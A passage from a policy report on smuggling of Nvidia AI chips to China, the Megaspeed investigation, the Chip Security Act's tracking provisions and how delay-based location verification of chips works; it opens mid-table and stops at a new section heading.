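| Case | Goods | Position when announced |
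|---|---|---|
| California, August 2025 | Chips worth tens of millions of dollars, including H100s | Charges against two people |
| Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s and ten computers with H100s intercepted | Charges against four people |
| Texas, December 2025 | H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million, exported or nearly so | Guilty pleas from one man and his company; charges against two others |
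| New York, March 2026 | Servers worth about $2.5 billion, sold to a company in South-East Asia | Charges against three people |

The Texas case is the strongest evidence here, because the defendants pleaded guilty. $160 million would buy about 6,000 chips at $27,000 each, the H200 price used earlier. Fewer than that reached China, because investigators seized some of the goods.

The New York case is more than fifteen times as large and must account for most of the Justice Department's "billions." The defendants include a co-founder of Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors didn't charge the company. They alleged that servers worth at least $510 million went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025, and that the defendants set out dummy servers to satisfy inspectors. These claims are unproven, but a grand jury found enough evidence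 to indict. Three months before the indictment, Nvidia had called a similar deception far-fetched.

Other governments have brought cases too. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 7,300 chips.

Prosecutions are likely to miss much of the smuggling, because American prosecutors can most easily bring a case when a suspect lives in the United States or the goods pass through it. If a company in one Asian country orders servers from a factory in another and resells them to China, prosecutors may have nobody they can easily arrest.

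### Estimates of the total

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) made the first widely quoted estimate of chip smuggling to China. The report, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used open sources such as press reports on smugglers and their deals. It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

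The top of that range is dozens of times the bottom. The estimate depends heavily on how many deals one assumes reporters missed for each one they found. The study is good evidence that smuggling went well beyond a few suitcases of chips, but its middle estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

The *Financial Times* based its $1 billion figure on sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 33,000 chips in three months, or 133,000 a year if the trade continued at the same rate. This is close to the think tank's middle estimate for 2024. The similarity between the two figures is only weak evidence that either is right, because they cover different years and smuggled chips often cost more than legal ones.

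SemiAnalysis estimated in 2026 that restricted Nvidia chips in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, which implies a much larger total. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. If all the chips were H100s, there would be about 1.1 million of them. If many were Blackwell chips, which use more electricity and calculate much faster, there would be fewer chips but more computing power.

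| Source | Period | Estimate | Rough number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | 140,000 (middle estimate) |
| *Financial Times* | About three months of 2025 | At least $1 billion | 33,000 or more |
| SemiAnalysis | All restricted chips in China by 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | 1.1 million, if all H100s |

At 140,000 chips a year, smugglers would need nearly eight years to move 1.1 million. So either smuggling grew quickly after 2024, or one of the estimates is very inaccurate. The larger figure is possible, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026.

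If SemiAnalysis's estimate is even roughly right, smugglers have supplied China with far more computing power than licensed H200 sales have. Licensed sales came to at most about 122,000 chips by late October 2026, about a ninth of the estimated number smuggled. The smuggled stock would also exceed the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei is likely to make in 2026. Much of the argument over H200 licences would then be about a fairly small part of China's supply.

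Smuggling also means that the controls have cost Nvidia less than its reported Chinese sales suggest, because the company gets paid for a chip even if it is later smuggled into China. That gives Nvidia a commercial reason not to look too hard for smuggling, though it could lose export privileges and face large fines if caught ignoring it.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed rents out computing power. It began in 2023 as an offshoot of the Chinese games company 7Road and quickly became one of Nvidia's larger customers in the region. The *New York Times* reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's products. The Associated Press's *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that Megaspeed bought "billions of dollars worth" of chips, which officials believe went to China.

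According to the Department of Justice, the investigation went like this:

1. In 2024 the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion, and began to investigate Megaspeed.
2. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company.
3. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive.
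4. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Investigators were asking Nvidia about Megaspeed in the same month that Huang said there was no evidence of diversion. He may not have known about their request for records, and being investigated isn't proof of smuggling.

Accounts also differ on when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Tim Teter told the House committees that he had directed Nvidia to block sales to Megaspeed in October 2025. He may have meant a later step, such as extending the block to Megaspeed's subsidiaries. If sales did not stop until October, Nvidia could have kept supplying Megaspeed for four months after the inspection.

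Nvidia stresses that it blocked Megaspeed without being ordered to. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that Megaspeed was neither on the Entity List nor the subject of an "is informed" letter. The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American products. An "is informed" letter is a notice to a single company, like the one Nvidia received in 2022. Nvidia's point is fair, because the government had suspected Megaspeed since 2024 and could have used either tool. But the block was voluntary only in a narrow sense, because it followed a request for records from federal investigators.

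Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Howard Lutnick for the government's delay in blacklisting Megaspeed. *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026) describes a CBS News report that Lutnick and a senior official repeatedly blocked scrutiny of companies suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. Lutnick called the report "fake news". He is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

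BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). It also added six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, some of them Megaspeed affiliates. The listed companies now need a licence for anything covered by American export controls, under a presumption of denial.

#### What remains unproven

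No public document proves that Megaspeed sent chips to China. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS justified the listing by a "significant risk" of diversion and didn't say that any had occurred. BIS needs only reasonable cause to list a company, while a prosecutor has to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt. As of 11 November there were no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). A Justice Department official later told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

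Singapore police investigated suspected false declarations over server purchases and found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence. But they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed, and Singapore has barred her from returning. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue.

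Megaspeed denies smuggling and says that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia inspected its sites over six months in 2025 and found no violations. In November 2026, Nvidia still described the diversion claims as "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). About a week later, the two US departments confirmed that they had an open criminal investigation.

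An inspection can show that chips were in a building on a particular day. To rule out diversion, somebody has to match every chip bought to one that is still there, or to a record of where it legally went. Suppose a company bought 60,000 chips and inspectors found all 5,000 they looked for. That would be a good sign, but it would leave 55,000 unchecked, and the company might have chosen which halls the inspectors saw.

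Megaspeed has begun reviewing its own export practices, according to AFP's *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). It has also announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted chips. A full count by serial number would be the most useful evidence so far, especially if someone other than Megaspeed did the counting.

### What Huang told Congress in December 2026

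In a written statement he brought to his House interview on 1 December, Huang said he believed Nvidia had complied with all export control laws and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any.

He conceded more under questioning, according to the Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They said he had seen reports of smuggling, didn't deny them, and called smuggling a "complex problem". They also said he wouldn't answer when they asked him several times whether he stood by his 2025 remark.

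The Republicans' summary was the most detailed account available that night, but the Republicans had an interest in making Huang look evasive. The senior Democrat on the committee gave a similar account. According to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. That is slightly stronger than not denying it. Huang removed the doubt two days later, when he publicly told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smuggling was happening.

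The Associated Press reported that the committees counted 138 instances of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in the full transcript of about 250 pages. Huang couldn't tell them how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned from those sales, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling. Although nobody expects the head of such a large company to remember every customer, Huang had known for weeks that Megaspeed would be the subject, and he knew one of its executives very well.

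Huang's written testimony to the Senate was also more cautious than his House statement. He had told the House that Megaspeed hadn't diverted chips, but he wrote to the Senate that he "did not believe" it was doing so, mentioned recent press reports that raised more questions, and said that Nvidia would investigate. He also left out the claim that Nvidia had complied with every export control law, although Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that he defended its compliance at the hearing.

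Teter said in his interview that in 2025 he learned of a meeting at which Jensen Huang, two senior Nvidia executives, Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer discussed the Singaporean government's investigation of Alice Huang. He understood that the executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". Lawmakers asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the US government as a favour to her, and Teter replied that one "must consider the possibility", the House Foreign Affairs Committee reported. This isn't evidence that Nvidia helped anyone smuggle chips, but a compliance department can hardly treat a customer normally if that customer has direct access to the chief executive.

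Senator Scott has ordered Nvidia to preserve its internal export control reviews and its communications with the Justice Department, according to *Sen Tim Scott orders Nvidia to preserve records in China chip investigation* (Williams and Cirrone, 2026). He has also asked the Commerce Department to keep its records and list every "is informed" letter since January 2025. The records and the list should show what Nvidia knew about Megaspeed and when, which the interviews mostly failed to establish.

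### What Nvidia checks and what it can't see

An American exporter has to check where a product is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it and whether the recipient is on a government blacklist. For advanced chips, it also has to find out whether the buyer's ultimate parent company is in China. It has to watch for warning signs, which BIS calls red flags, and resolve them before shipping.

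Simple arithmetic can reveal some red flags. If a customer orders 8,000 H100s, which need about 11 megawatts to run, but its only data centre has a two-megawatt supply, most of the chips must be going somewhere else. Other red flags include a very new company placing a very large order and a buyer that won't say who its own customers are.

Nvidia's defence relies on what it knew or believed. Under BIS's regulations, a company "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. BIS can infer that awareness if the company deliberately avoids the facts, so exporters can't protect themselves by declining to ask. A criminal conviction requires proof that the company broke the law wilfully, but BIS can impose civil penalties for many violations without proving knowledge. Nvidia could therefore be fined even if it believed everything Huang says it believed.

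Huang told the Senate in general terms that a global team at Nvidia evaluates potential sales, conducts due diligence on customers and looks for red flags. The company has added a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on national security and export controls. Most of this is new, and it is too early to tell whether it will change which orders Nvidia refuses.

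Even a careful team would have trouble tracking a chip after the first sale. Nvidia sells many chips to manufacturers that build them into servers. A manufacturer may sell the servers to a distributor, which sells them to a cloud company, which may resell some of them a year later. Nvidia has a contract with the manufacturer and can ask it about the next buyer, but each further sale adds someone who may lie or not know the answer. Once a server is resold privately, Nvidia may hear nothing more about it unless someone asks for a repair.

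The same chain can weaken Nvidia's decision to stop selling to a company. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told the manufacturers that supply South-East Asia about a sales block. If so, the blocked company could have kept buying servers with Nvidia chips from a manufacturer that didn't know about the block.

Teter also said that in 2025 he might not have suspected smuggling if up to 50 Blackwell chips could not be located. That could be reasonable for a customer with 50,000 chips, since 50 would be 0.1% of the total and some chips are always in storage or under repair. It would be much less reasonable if inspectors had looked for only 500 chips.

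Huang told the senators that no company could stop smuggling alone. He has a point about resale, because Nvidia has no power to search warehouses or subpoena bank records to uncover it. But Nvidia designs the chips and could build them to report their location. It offers location reporting to customers but doesn't want Congress to require it.

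## Why Nvidia rejects kill switches, backdoors and required tracking

Nvidia's main public argument against required tracking is that government-mandated controls make chips less secure. This argument is strong against a remote shut-off but much weaker against a location check. Nvidia and some of its critics have often treated the two as one proposal.

### Three functions with different risks

A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely. A backdoor is a hidden way into a chip, and location verification only checks where a chip is. The table compares what each would allow.

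| Function | What the person holding it can do | What a thief who stole it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | Stop the chip | Shut down data centres, or demand money not to |
| Backdoor | Read or change what the chip is working on | Steal models and private data |
| Location check | Learn roughly where the chip is | Find data centres, or make a smuggled chip seem to be somewhere legal |

Location tracking can overlap with kill switches and backdoors. A location check acts as a kill switch if the chip stops working whenever it fails the check, an arrangement called geofencing. The software that answers location requests could also contain a flaw that lets attackers in. But requiring chips to report their location does not automatically create a kill switch or a security flaw.

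### What the Chip Security Act requires

The main proposal for tracking is the Chip Security Act, one of the three chip bills that congressional leaders want in the annual defence bill. Two Republicans led it, Tom Cotton of Arkansas in the Senate and Bill Huizenga of Michigan in the House. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the House version on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The original text, published by Huizenga's office as *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the commerce secretary 180 days to require location verification on every chip it covered.

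A newer text is more flexible. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a version dated 28 June, would have the secretary require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism has to show reliably whether someone has illegally moved the chip to China or another country of concern. Any of these would count:

- Periodic inspections or stock counts at the buyer's approved site.
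- Periodic statements, from an American company or another that the secretary trusts, that all the chips are accounted for. An American company has to keep secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.
- Location checks in which the chip answers signals from a trusted server, using software or firmware.
- Any other method that the secretary decides can show with significant confidence that the chip is not somewhere illegal.

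The secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies. Microsoft, for example, might only have to certify that it still had every chip in its Malaysian data centre, while a new local cloud company might have to run location checks.

Huizenga's text also says it doesn't direct the secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing or anything else that would hinder a chip's functions or meaningfully weaken its cybersecurity. It doesn't direct the secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, either. It doesn't cover chips in the United States or products that aren't designed or marketed for data centres.

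The bill doesn't direct the secretary to require kill switches, but Nvidia can fairly say that it leaves them possible. BIS would keep all its existing powers under the 2018 export control act. The bill also requires the secretary to study further ways to prevent unauthorised use of chips, and a future secretary might decide that a remote shut-off was one of them. However, the study would have to consider whether each method introduced new vulnerabilities, and the secretary would have to give priority to reducing security risks.

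The provision on records is more intrusive than a yes-or-no check for smuggling. The secretary could keep a register of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and could require anyone from the designer to the distributor to supply the information. A foreign buyer might accept a smuggling check but still object to being listed in an American government register.

The Chip Security Act has become weaker with each version. The table draws on Huizenga's texts of the bill and on *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post that compares the original with the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026.

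| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| A duty to report chips that fail a check | Within 180 days | Within one year | Optional |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Requiring stronger mechanisms the secretary thinks appropriate | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |

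If Trump signed the June version at the end of December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due by the end of 2027. Stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030, two years after the first study. Rehman, who has no legal training, assumes that the Semiconductor Industry Association's pressure lengthened the deadlines. That is plausible, but 180 days was also very little time to write a technical rule for chips worldwide.

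### Pressure from Washington and Beijing

The sponsors argue that officials approve a sale to a particular place but usually cannot tell whether the chip stays there. In the House Select Committee on China's *Smuggling Case Shows Urgent Need for Bipartisan Chip Security Act*, cosponsor John Moolenaar responded to a smuggling indictment by calling for mandatory location verification.

Supporters also argued from the start that the technology existed. Shortly before the bill appeared, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* described Representative Bill Foster's plan for a tracking law. Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters that the company already tracked the location of its own AI chips for security. But Google controls both its chips and the buildings they are in, so its task is easier than tracking chips Nvidia has sold to others.

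At the end of July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that H20 sales could resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia* reports that the regulator wanted Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a backdoor. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips.

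The summons gave Nvidia a reason to say little in public about tracking, whatever its engineers thought. If it had told Congress that it could easily locate its chips, Chinese officials could have cited this as evidence that an American company could monitor Chinese data centres. The bill's sponsors, in turn, could have used a denial to Beijing as an argument for requiring tracking.

Beijing's suspicion may have been sincere, but a security warning also let it discourage companies from buying the H20 without officially banning the chip. The summons is therefore better evidence of how a government can use tracking proposals against Nvidia than of how worried ordinary customers were.

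### David Reber's argument

David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, responded on 5 August 2025 in Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post on the company's blog. It was addressed to both governments, in effect, since it denied that Nvidia's chips contained such functions and argued that they never should. His argument has these steps:

1. Nvidia's chips run important equipment, including medical scanners and air-traffic radar.
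2. A built-in way to disable or enter them would be a single point of failure, and hostile hackers would try to use it.
3. Good security relies on several layers of protection and on removing vulnerabilities. Governments and companies worked together to do this with Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.
4. The US government tried a built-in access system in the 1990s, the Clipper chip, and it failed.
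5. Phone owners can choose functions such as "find my phone", whereas a hardware control is permanent and beyond their control.

The second step is convincing for kill switches. If one secret key could disable all 100,000 chips in a company's data centres, an attacker who stole it could stop every service running on them, and the owner could do nothing until Nvidia replaced the key. Such thefts have happened. In 2022 a hacking group stole two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, and criminals used them to make malicious software look like Nvidia's.

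The 2022 theft also shows that Nvidia already depends on secrets that would be dangerous if stolen. A kill switch would add another, unusually powerful one. That is a good reason not to build a kill switch, but it is an argument about the degree of risk, and Reber presents it as a matter of principle.

If the server that sends the signals for a location check breaks down, officials temporarily lose track of some chips, but the chips keep working unless somebody has programmed them to stop. The first step of Reber's argument also matters less for location checks, because the 2026 text excludes products that aren't designed or marketed for data centres. That should exclude most of the chips in the scanners, casino machines and game consoles he mentions.

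The remaining risk comes from the extra software. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argued that required location checks could compromise the systems that the chips run. This is possible, because attackers can probe any program that accepts messages from outside. But nearly all the networking software in a data centre carries the same risk, and engineers normally respond by keeping such programs small and testing them.

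The Center for AI Safety, a group that campaigns for the bill, replied that chips already transmit data on their temperature and power use, so adding location would require little technical change. But a data centre can keep temperature readings inside its own network, whereas it would have to prove its chips' location to someone outside. The group's better reply is that the bill allows periodic inspections, which would suit data centres that keep their chips offline for security.

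Reber's fifth step distinguishes software from hardware and voluntary tools from required ones. The first distinction is a weak objection to the current bill, which doesn't direct anyone to change hardware. The second is real, but a tool that owners can switch off would do little to catch smugglers who lie about where their chips are, since they would switch it off.

He compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. A location check is more like a lender keeping a tracker in a car until the buyer pays off the loan. The buyer knows about the tracker and can still drive. Some chip buyers would still dislike location checks, and they would have less choice if every American chipmaker had to include them.

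The bill as it stood in 2025 partly explains Reber's broad argument. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, which reposted a news report, described the original bill as leaving remote kill switches possible. But sponsors were already considering gentler methods. The House Rules Committee had a draft dated 15 July, three weeks before Reber's post, that counted inspections and company certifications as security mechanisms. Reber didn't discuss inspections or certifications.

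### Whether the Clipper comparison fits

The National Security Agency, the US agency that intercepts communications, designed the Clipper chip to encrypt telephone calls while letting the government listen when it had legal authority. The Clinton administration announced it in 1993. It worked roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer gave each chip its own secret key, and two government bodies each kept half of it.
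2. When two people made a call, their chips agreed on a temporary key to encrypt it.
3. Each chip also sent a short block of data containing the temporary key, locked so that the government could open it with the chip's secret key.
4. An agency with legal authority could obtain the two halves, unlock the temporary key and listen to the call.

Reber draws two lessons from this. The first is that researchers found serious flaws in the system. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found the best-known one in 1994. The receiving chip was supposed to reject a call without a valid block of data, but it tested the block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed, usually in under an hour, and then make encrypted calls that the government couldn't unlock.

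The flaw Blaze found let users escape government surveillance while keeping the encryption. It didn't let outsiders listen to calls, so it is a poor illustration of Reber's point about hackers. It is a better warning to the bill's supporters that a determined owner may defeat a control built into a device he physically holds. A company hiding a smuggled chip would have the same motive to fake the chip's location.

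The comparison with hostile access is stronger for the government's store of keys, because anyone who obtained both halves of the keys could have listened to a great many private calls. A kill switch would also concentrate a lot of power in a few secrets. A location check needs some way to identify each chip, but someone who stole the identifying keys could mostly only impersonate chips. The thief could not read a customer's data unless the check's software had another flaw.

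Reber's second lesson, that the existence of government access undermined users' confidence, fits much better. Few people wanted to buy a telephone with a built-in way for the American government to listen, and foreign customers had even less reason to trust it. Clipper failed commercially, and the government abandoned it within a few years. A location check is much less intrusive than Clipper was, but a foreign buyer may dislike any built-in function that serves the American government.

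### The industry's doubts and Foster's account

The Semiconductor Industry Association objected in March 2026 that the bill's tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that the association also called the security features complex, costly and unproven, but that several companies supported the bill. One of them, GeoComply, specialises in checking locations, so the bill could bring it new business.

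"Untested" is the fairest of the association's descriptions. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, pointed out that developers had demonstrated location checks on H100s. But officials can learn little from a demonstration on a few chips about how often checks on millions of chips would fail for innocent reasons. If three million covered chips were abroad and one in a thousand failed a monthly check because of a network fault or a repair, there would be 3,000 unexplained failures a month even without any smuggling.

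BIS would have few people to investigate reported failures. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the official cost estimate for the March version, estimates that the extra work would require ten full-time employees and cost $12 million over 2026–2031. If all ten did nothing else, each would have 300 failures a month to investigate. The June text gives companies reasonable time to explain or repair a failure before they report it, which should eliminate most of the reports.

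"Potentially infeasible" is harder to defend as a description of the whole bill, because inspections are possible and the text limits the secretary to techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. The objection makes more sense against signal-based checks at every site. Trade associations wanted proof that these checks worked at a global scale before the law took effect. The Center for AI Safety replied that nobody could prove this without deploying them. Introducing the checks gradually, starting with the countries where smuggling is most likely, would partly satisfy both sides.

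The budget office estimates that supplying information to the government would cost companies less than $214 million a year. That doesn't settle the complaint about cost, because the estimate leaves out the mechanisms themselves. Under the law the office applies, conditions attached to an export licence don't count as mandates on business.

Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia casts doubt on how strongly the company believed the association's objection. Foster, a Democrat from Illinois and a former physicist, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives responded to the technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said they never put anything in writing. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could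 Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account.

Foster's account is believable, although he is a cosponsor with an obvious interest in saying that his bill is practical, and no document supports his memory of the conversations. The Center for AI Safety quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool can indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia's representatives may have meant only that a basic version was possible. That is compatible with doubts about cost and reliability, but much harder to reconcile with the suggestion that the whole idea might be infeasible.

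Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and have to prove it had one before connecting. If a missing or expired licence stopped the chip, whoever issued the licences would have a kill switch. So Nvidia's fear that location checks will lead to shut-offs is reasonable, at least as a prediction of what some of the current bill's supporters will ask for next.

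### Buyers' trust abroad

Nvidia also has a commercial reason to resist. A government ministry or bank in another country may not want Washington to know where its computers are, even if the tracking is perfectly secure. Dataquest's opinion article *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* predicted that Chinese companies would advertise their chips as "tracking-free". It also criticized one version of the bill for raising the possibility of "workload verification", which would report on the tasks that chips were running. Many customers would object to that far more than to a location check, because it would reveal information about their business.

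For now, few buyers could act on such objections. AMD would have to follow the same rules, and Huawei can't meet demand even in China. Buyers also have reason to distrust Chinese chips, because China's 2017 intelligence law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work. Nvidia faces more danger towards 2030, when Huawei may have chips to spare and could offer them to governments that already worry about depending on the United States. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also raised the question of whether built-in controls would preserve or erode trust in American technology.

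The June text includes provisions meant to limit the commercial damage. The secretary would have to assess foreign competitors every year and could waive the requirements, but only after finding that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, conflicted with national security and created a problem that existing export controls couldn't solve. Because all three findings are required, Nvidia couldn't count on a waiver just because it had lost a few orders.

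A provision more useful to Nvidia calls for the secretary to recommend looser export controls for chips with security mechanisms. A Malaysian cloud company, which now needs a licence for any number of advanced chips, might welcome location checks if they helped it get a licence sooner. Tracking could therefore reduce or increase Nvidia's sales, depending partly on what the government offers in exchange, and the bill only calls for recommendations.

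Tracking would almost certainly hurt Nvidia's sales in China. The bill covers chips sent to any foreign country, so it would apply to H200s that BIS had licensed for Chinese buyers. Those buyers would have to accept inspections, supervision by a trusted company or location checks. Their regulator has already publicly questioned whether Nvidia's chips are safe. In July 2026 the Chinese embassy in Washington also objected to the bill, warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

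Nvidia now requires certain overseas cloud providers to use location software, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). This suggests that it expects some foreign customers to tolerate compulsory checks, even though Reber distinguished good tools from bad ones by whether they were optional. Nvidia can still object that a law would be harder to change than its own sales terms, and that foreign buyers might trust a supplier with their location more readily than they would trust the US government.

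## How a chip's location can be verified

A location check has to be reliable even when the chip's owner is lying. Researchers generally favour timing how long a chip takes to respond to a message from a server in a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick enough response proves that the chip is near the server.

By 2001, network researchers were already estimating computers' locations from network delays, according to *D-GATE* (2023), a paper on controlling where and when people can use data. By 2013, others had proposed using this method to check that cloud companies kept data where they had promised. In 2024, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, applied the method to AI chips.

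### From reply time to distance

The check has these steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that never leaves the chip, and keeps a matching public key.
2. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
4. The server stops the clock and uses the public key to confirm that this chip signed this number.
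5. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The number has to be new so that someone near the server can't replay a recorded reply. The key also has to stay in the chip, or a computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in China.

The conversion is simple:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to reach the chip and return, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 300 × 5 ÷ 2 = 750 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. The chip therefore can't be in Shenzhen, whatever its owner has done to the network.

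Most internet traffic travels through optical fibre, where light moves at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Using the fibre speed to calculate the chip's maximum distance from a server gives a smaller circle of possible locations for the same response time.

| Round-trip time to Singapore | Maximum distance at the speed of light | Maximum distance at fibre speed | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
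|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km | No |
| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | 500 km | No |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | Only if the signal beat fibre speed |
| 40 milliseconds | 6,000 km | 4,000 km | Yes |

The smaller circle is reliable only if nobody can build a link faster than the server assumes, but radio signals travel through air at nearly the speed of light. The risk of error is greater if the server estimates distance from typical internet delays, because ordinary traffic takes detours and waits in queues. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that unusually fast connections could make a chip seem to be somewhere it isn't. No connection can exceed the speed of light, so calculating distance from that limit is safer but gives a larger circle.

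Each millisecond a chip spends signing also adds 150 km to the maximum distance, assuming signals travel at the speed of light. The server can subtract the usual signing time, but the result is then reliable only if nobody can make the chip sign faster.

Several landmarks can narrow the area. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining distances from different servers to find the region that fits them all. If the chip in the example also answers a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 1 millisecond, it must be within 150 km of that city, which rules out Singapore, about 315 km away.

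### Why a slow reply proves nothing

A chip in the same building as the Singapore landmark could take 40 milliseconds to answer because the network was busy, the message took a roundabout route or the owner delayed the reply. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) formally states that whoever controls the computer can lengthen the measured time but can't cut it below the signal's true travel time. If the reply is slow, the chip could therefore be next door, in Shenzhen or anywhere else in a very large circle.

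The check can therefore prove that a chip is near an approved site, but it can't prove that a chip is in China. A landmark inside China wouldn't help much, since a smuggler could delay the replies to it. A workable rule would have to make owners show that their chips are near an approved site, and treat failure to do so as a reason to investigate.

A chip that doesn't respond might be in China, or it might be broken, switched off or in a box. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it wouldn't detect a chip being diverted in transit.

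Detecting smuggling depends on records as well as response times. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 10,000 chips, and 8,000 of them respond to a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur quickly enough to show they are nearby. The other 2,000 may be spares, or the company may have sold them. Investigators can ask about those 2,000 serial numbers only if a record shows that all 10,000 chips should have responded.

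*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends making a single organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip changes hands. This could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. Otherwise, a chip could disappear from the records at its second or third resale, when Nvidia already tends to lose track of its products.

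A commentary in Tech Policy Press objects that location checks reveal little about who is using a chip. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers or an intermediary with ties to China, and the delay check would give the same result. The objection is correct, but it is a reason to check users as well as locations. Avellar and Grunewald propose separate audits of how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer.

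### Tests, accuracy and cost

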